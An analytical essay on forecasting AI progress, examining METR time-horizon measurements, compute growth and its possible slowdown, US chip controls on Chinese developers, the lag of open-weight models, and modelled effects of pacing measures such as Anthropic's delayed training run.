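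Faster growth in compute explains only part of the gap. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, which would have increased its compute 4- to 4.5-fold with the usual improvement in price-performance. In OpenAI's past data, time horizons and compute grew at nearly the same rate, so under the model this increase would give a time horizon of 13 to 15 hours, not 40. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, so the true increase in compute was, if anything, smaller, and the unexplained part of the gap larger.

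Automated research is one possible reason. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up the company's progress, though METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But time horizons had started growing faster before most of that effect appeared. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 197 days for the whole period since 2019.

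Another likely reason is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning, which improves models at the kind of task METR uses. They could increase this training quickly while it used a small share of their compute. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. If this explains most of the acceleration, time horizons will go back to growing at roughly the old pace, from a higher starting point.

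The model's ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth was therefore too low for 2026. That year's results do not test the model's main claim, that slower compute growth would proportionally slow the growth of time horizons, because the leading developers' compute growth has not yet slowed.

### What the latest time horizons measure

To find a model's 50% time horizon, METR fits a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. This is not a measure of how long an AI system can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares AI systems with a new hire or freelancer who has little knowledge of the project, on tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

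The estimates become unreliable when a model can do nearly all of the tasks. The version of the test used until mid-2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had timed people on only five of the test's 31 long tasks and had estimated the length of the others.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, shows how much this matters. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. In another check, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's results had improved. The original curve had been too flat because the model had failed a few very easy tasks, and there were no very long tasks to correct the curve at the long end.

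The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast by about four months if time horizons double every 3.6 months, but by 17 months if they double every 14. Errors in today's measurements therefore shift the forecast more if a compute slowdown lengthens the doubling time.

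Equal percentage gains in time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the fast growth between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of early 2025 came from this easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so this objection does not apply to growth since early 2025.

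A larger problem is that the tasks may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. An extrapolation of METR's results gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, less than a hundredth of that, and Google's was about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

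The comparison is not quite fair to METR, because the 26.7 hours came from scores on another index rather than METR's own tests. Some real requests may also be impossible for anyone to complete. But the gap is still hard to dismiss, because a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or four years at one doubling every seven months.

Results from METR's new tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

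A forecaster should therefore say which kind of task a date refers to. "One-month tasks in 2029" could mean self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark, or a month of ordinary work with colleagues and changing goals. One of the original METR paper's main authors warns in a post for METR that month-long horizons are poorly defined for this reason. All of METR's earlier tasks were self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others.

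### Putting weights on scenarios

For example, we can forecast when AI models will reach a one-month (167-hour) time horizon at 80% reliability on tasks like METR's. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same holds for models with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, their 80% horizon is about 4 hours, and reaching 167 hours takes 5.4 doublings.

The example starts in December 2026 and assumes that slower compute growth affects new models from the beginning of 2029.

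| Scenario | Weight | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months | 40% | July 2028 |
| Doubling time returns to seven months, and automated research makes up for slower compute | 25% | January 2030 |
| Doubling time returns to seven months, then rises to 12 as algorithms slow by a third | 20% | autumn 2030 |
| Doubling time returns to seven months, then rises to about 19, as in the forecast based on OpenAI's projection | 10% | autumn 2031 |
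| Progress on long tasks stalls for some other reason | 5% | after 2035 |

The weights are judgements. The recent pace gets the most weight because growth has been faster than the old trend for several years, but it gets less than half of the total because some of the causes may not last. Among the slower scenarios, the one in which automated research makes up for slower compute growth gets the most weight, given the evidence that AI is already speeding up research.

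Each date is itself uncertain. If the first four each have a standard deviation of one year, the median of the whole forecast is late 2029, and the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving between late 2027 and spring 2032.

The forecaster can now measure the effect of the compute slowdown by removing it, which moves the milestone to January 2030 in the third and fourth scenarios. The median becomes about four months earlier, and the late end of the range about ten months earlier. The slowdown has little effect on the median because in the most heavily weighted scenario, AI reaches the milestone before compute slows.

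Halving the weight on the recent pace, and dividing the removed weight among the three scenarios with a seven-month doubling time, would put the median in spring 2030. For this milestone, the forecast depends about as much on whether the recent pace will last as on how a compute slowdown would affect AI progress.

The slowdown delays harder milestones by more. It delays a one-year time horizon at 80% reliability by 27 months in the third scenario, instead of nine, and by more than five years in the fourth, instead of under two.

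### Common errors in reporting a forecast

The most common error is to publish a single date. A post for METR gives an example from the AI Futures Project's earlier model, in which one parameter sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. There is little data on this parameter, yet changing it moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Anyone who publishes a date from such a model should also publish the dates that other plausible values would give.

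*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows the advantage of forecasting a range. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The result reported in November, about a working week, is at the upper edge of her range. From her median alone, readers could not have told whether this result was a moderate surprise or a sign that her whole method had failed.

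Another frequent mistake is to start a forecast from a benchmark near its ceiling. Cotra gives the 95% range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are 3.6 doublings apart, so at one doubling every seven months, forecasts that start from them differ by more than two years. A trend fitted to many models is a better starting point, with less weight on the newest models when they fail few of the test's tasks. METR's November update added longer tasks, which should help, but people have completed few tasks of that length under timed conditions, so errors in the estimated human times will matter more.

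Forecasters can also count automation twice. The doubling time of 3.6 months already includes whatever AI contributed to research in 2026, so applying METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic to it counts that contribution again. The estimate belongs with the older seven-month trend, which formed when AI contributed little to research.

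## Checking the forecast against times when compute was short

Forecasters can check their assumptions about a compute slowdown against times when developers had less compute than they wanted or than the trend implied. Three recent cases roughly fit. The largest training runs barely grew between 2018 and 2021, Chinese developers have worked under US chip controls since 2022, and Anthropic put off a training run in November 2026. For each case, a forecaster needs to know whether compute grew more slowly or was just at a lower level.

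### The pause in record training runs, 2018–2021

*“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, an online essay from spring 2021, reported less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training runs since 2018, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Epoch AI's figures roughly agree. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, the record holder in OpenAI's 2018 data, and used about 2.2 times as much compute. That is just over one doubling, while OpenAI's trend implied about nine over that period.

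Estimates for single runs were very uncertain, though. Those for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, differed by up to a factor of 40. An early calculation took a DeepMind blog post to mean that 600 agents had each trained for 14 days on 16 of Google's AI chips. That gives 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have kept the trend going into 2019. The essay treated the agents as taking turns on the chips, used numbers from DeepMind's later paper, and got 2 × 10^23. A commenter then pointed out that this calculation confused single chips with whole boards, and lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22.

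The trend had ended by 2021, whichever estimate is right. The essay estimated that a run on the trend line would need about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion. Those figures look too low. If compute had grown tenfold a year since AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have used about 1,400 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million, so at the same price per operation the larger run would have cost $7 billion to $17 billion.

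AlphaGo Zero was probably an outlier. A forecaster can check this by leaving it out and drawing a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-3 in 2020. Compute on that line grows 5.7-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI finds for leading language models since 2020. AlphaGo Zero used more than 40 times as much compute as the line gives for October 2017. One company may have spent unusually heavily on one game, and the rest of the field took until 2020 to use as much compute. A line through two points is crude, but growth never returned to OpenAI's tenfold rate, which makes the lower rate more believable.

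Compute for language models grew without a pause. Training the first transformer took about 7 × 10^18 FLOP in 2017, and GPT-3 used more than 40,000 times as much three years later. Abilities improved quickly too. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs but often strayed off topic. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters and could translate, answer questions or write simple code after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Epoch AI dates the first AI systems able to hold a long, coherent conversation to about 2020. METR later put the 50% time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at about two seconds and nine seconds. Horizons therefore doubled every seven months, the same rate as in the later trend.

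Language models improved during these years while their own compute was growing extremely fast, so the period is not proof that AI can progress without more compute.

Other systems from the period are better evidence for that view. AlphaStar reached the top league of human players in a game with hidden information and far more possible moves than Go. If either of the lower estimates is right, it did this with roughly AlphaGo Zero's compute or less. But AlphaStar saved compute by first imitating human games, which AlphaGo Zero did not do. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP by the essay's estimate, less than a thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero. Researchers can evidently make important advances with modest amounts of compute when a problem suits their methods, but these two examples don't show how often this happens.

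Commenters on the essay suggested two reasons for the pause. One was a disruption in chip supply, which might be temporary. The other was that research money is limited, so a company needs a reason to train a much larger model, such as a product that would earn back the cost. The second reason fits later events better, because spending rose quickly once language models began to look useful.

If no one has confirmed a training run larger than Grok 4's by 2027, the reason may be that developers have moved their chips to a different kind of training, as they did after AlphaGo Zero.

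### What DeepSeek did with fewer chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. DeepSeek also reported that turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons step by step, took 512 H800s and cost another $294,000.

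These figures leave out the experiments that came before the final run. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. If DeepSeek was similar, its research compute cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

DeepSeek has said it needs more compute. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been a problem. In the technical report on V3.2, its late-2025 model, the company said that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading models because it was trained with fewer operations. The report is more convincing than Liang's statement, because he may have had political reasons to complain about export controls, while in the report the company was explaining a weakness in its own product.

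### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the gap compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day any publicly available closed model had an equal score. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its capabilities index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests, and an undated web page, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, tracks every open-weight model that set a new record.

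| Source | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, on the day of release | DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Time horizon | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
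| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Overall score | DeepSeek-V3 9.8 months, recent models 2–3.5 months |

The lag was longest around DeepSeek-V3 in one of these comparisons and shortest around R1 in another, though the two models came out less than a month apart. Both results could be right, because R1 is V3 with additional training in reasoning, a method OpenAI had introduced in September 2024, 130 days before R1. This cheap addition seems to have removed about half of the lag, which shows how quickly a follower can copy a new method when the leaders have only begun to use it.

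The lags on private tests are about twice as long as on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by training on similar questions, so the private results are probably closer to the real gap. Raschka also notes that the leading developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag even longer.

An open-weight model's lag is also smallest on the day of its release. The lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had been released in the meantime.

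A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. When they speed up, a follower can appear to be catching up even though the gap in ability stays the same. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At their average pace since late 2024, 14 points a year, the leaders would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. The measured lag is four months, which suggests that the leaders moved faster in 2026.

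### Why chip controls are a poor test of slower growth

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Suppose a follower always has a ninth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms. On the old trend, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, or 3.8 doublings. A ninefold difference is 3.2 doublings, so the follower should be about 10 months behind.

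This is close to the lag on private tests and much longer than the lag on public ones. The calculation is rough, because a country's total compute is not the amount one company uses for training. Even so, it shows that a large difference in compute can cause a fairly short delay when the leader is growing fast, so a four-month lag would not prove that compute is unimportant.

The example also shows why chip controls provide little evidence about a compute slowdown. The follower has less compute than the leader, but its compute and abilities grow just as fast, so its lag stays at 10 months. To learn about slower growth, a forecaster would need to compare each Chinese developer's compute growth with its progress, and few companies publish enough to do this. Mozilla estimates that time horizons doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, but open models can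 improve faster than the leaders only until they catch up.

The controls also limited compute less than their wording suggests, because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers providers outside China, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). A company that rented chips abroad may have had plenty of compute, at a price, while China was under export controls.

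Published research and distillation, which means training on another model's answers, also helped. Epoch AI argues that distillation mostly lets more developers reach an existing level of ability and does little to improve the leading models.

Amazon is a useful comparison because US export controls do not limit its access to chips. On 3 December 2026, its Ergo model led American open-weight models but was 177 days behind the closed leaders by Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi, but access to chips alone does not determine how far behind a developer is.

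### What happens if followers lose overseas compute

A better test may have begun in November 2026, when a US rule started requiring Chinese companies to get a licence to use large amounts of advanced American computing power overseas. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute.

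This supports the view that compute limits progress, but it is a forecast by a company that would prefer looser rules. It also concerns a sudden loss of compute, a much harsher change than slower growth.

Doubling the time between releases also doesn't necessarily halve progress. Suppose Moonshot's models are always 64 days behind the leaders on release and nobody else improves on them between releases. Moonshot would be about five months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and about eight months behind if it released one every 12 months. Its models would improve just as fast over the long run on the slower schedule, but in larger steps. Progress slows only if each new model comes out further behind the leaders than the last, which may happen if the company has less compute for both training and experiments.

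At almost the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the U.S. government and American companies restricting methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One of The Business Times' sources said the model was late partly because of better safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could push the release into 2027.

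If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, a forecaster should therefore not attribute the whole change to compute. If the companies that rented most of their chips abroad fall behind while those with their own chips do not, compute is the likelier cause. If they all fall behind by about the same amount, losing access to the leaders' answers probably hurt them more than losing the chips.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

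In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

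Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller estimate from the AI Futures Project's model, which predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two assessments measure different things. A six-week delay can make a company lose its place in a race without delaying the whole field by nearly as long.

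The estimate is so small mainly because the model assumes that research continues. A delay of two to three days is what would result if research ran 5–7% slower for six weeks and then returned to its old pace. Three things keep the loss small:

- Researchers keep finding better methods, and the delayed run can use them. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, they improve by about 15% in six weeks. If the developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it also has 17% more compute by then. Together these give the later run about 35% more effective compute.
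- The company can keep improving its existing models with post-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.
- Automated research continues with the current model, which is only slightly worse than the one that would have replaced it.

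The delay might be an even smaller change than it appears. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't tell without knowing the original schedule.

### Why a short delay differs from slower growth

The same group and others have modelled several other restrictions, which have much larger effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) studies rules that make a company wait before it uses a new model for its own research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) studies a cap on the share of compute a company may use to make its models more capable.

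| Restriction | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Every new model waits 14 days before it helps with research | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 37 days until superintelligence |
| Every new model waits 60 days | about 2 months until AI research is fully automated, 126 days until superintelligence |
| Research on capabilities gets at most 15% of compute from January 2027 | about a year until an intelligence explosion |

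The first three restrictions leave the amount of research compute unchanged. The cap reduces it for as long as the rule lasts, so the cap is the closest of the four to a compute slowdown. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for this kind of research, and the cap cuts that share by about three-quarters.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, if labour stays the same and research compute falls from 64% to 15% of total compute, progress slows to about 52% of its old pace. If automated researchers do all the work and the chips running them are cut in the same proportion, it slows to about 23%.

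Tadepalli also questions METR's estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, and after allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If that is right, automated research has so far relied on fast-growing compute and would make up for less of a slowdown in compute growth than METR's estimate suggests.

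All the delays in the table are outputs of versions of the AI Futures Project's model, not observations, so their agreement is not independent support. Because the model assumes that research compute matters, it cannot prove that a compute slowdown would hold back progress, but it does show why the length of a restriction matters so much.

After a short delay, a developer still has the chips it would have had anyway, plus any better methods its researchers found in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues warn that, after a limit on pretraining alone, a company could use those methods to return quickly to near the old trend. A company under a cap on research compute also keeps its chips, and can move them back to research when the cap ends.

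A slowdown caused by a shortage of money or chip factories leaves no such reserve. Suppose a developer's compute has been growing fourfold a year. If the developer delays one training run by six weeks, it can still have as much compute a year later as it planned. If growth drops to twofold instead, the developer falls further behind that plan every year. It can't catch up just by ending the slowdown, because nobody built the missing chips.

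### What followers owe to leaders

A developer that follows a leader needs less compute because the leader has already run the experiments that failed, trained the large model whose answers others can copy, and shown which methods are worth trying. People often cite DeepSeek's success to argue that developers could manage with much less compute, but when DeepSeek trained R1, it already knew from OpenAI's product that training a model to reason would work.

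The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the same point about policy. It predicts that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The reasoning also applies if the leaders slow down because they run out of money or chips.

Suppose a leader and a follower both slow to 58% of their old pace, the estimate for a compute slowdown without help from automated research. The follower's lag would grow from 10 months to about 17 because it would take longer to cover the same gap in ability. Both would have slowed equally, so the longer lag would not be evidence that scarcity had hurt the follower more. The follower would also have no leader still moving at the old pace.

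Some of what followers learn would still help, because the methods DeepSeek invented itself save compute for leaders too. A forecaster estimating how efficient the industry could become when compute is short should count these inventions but not the savings from copying.
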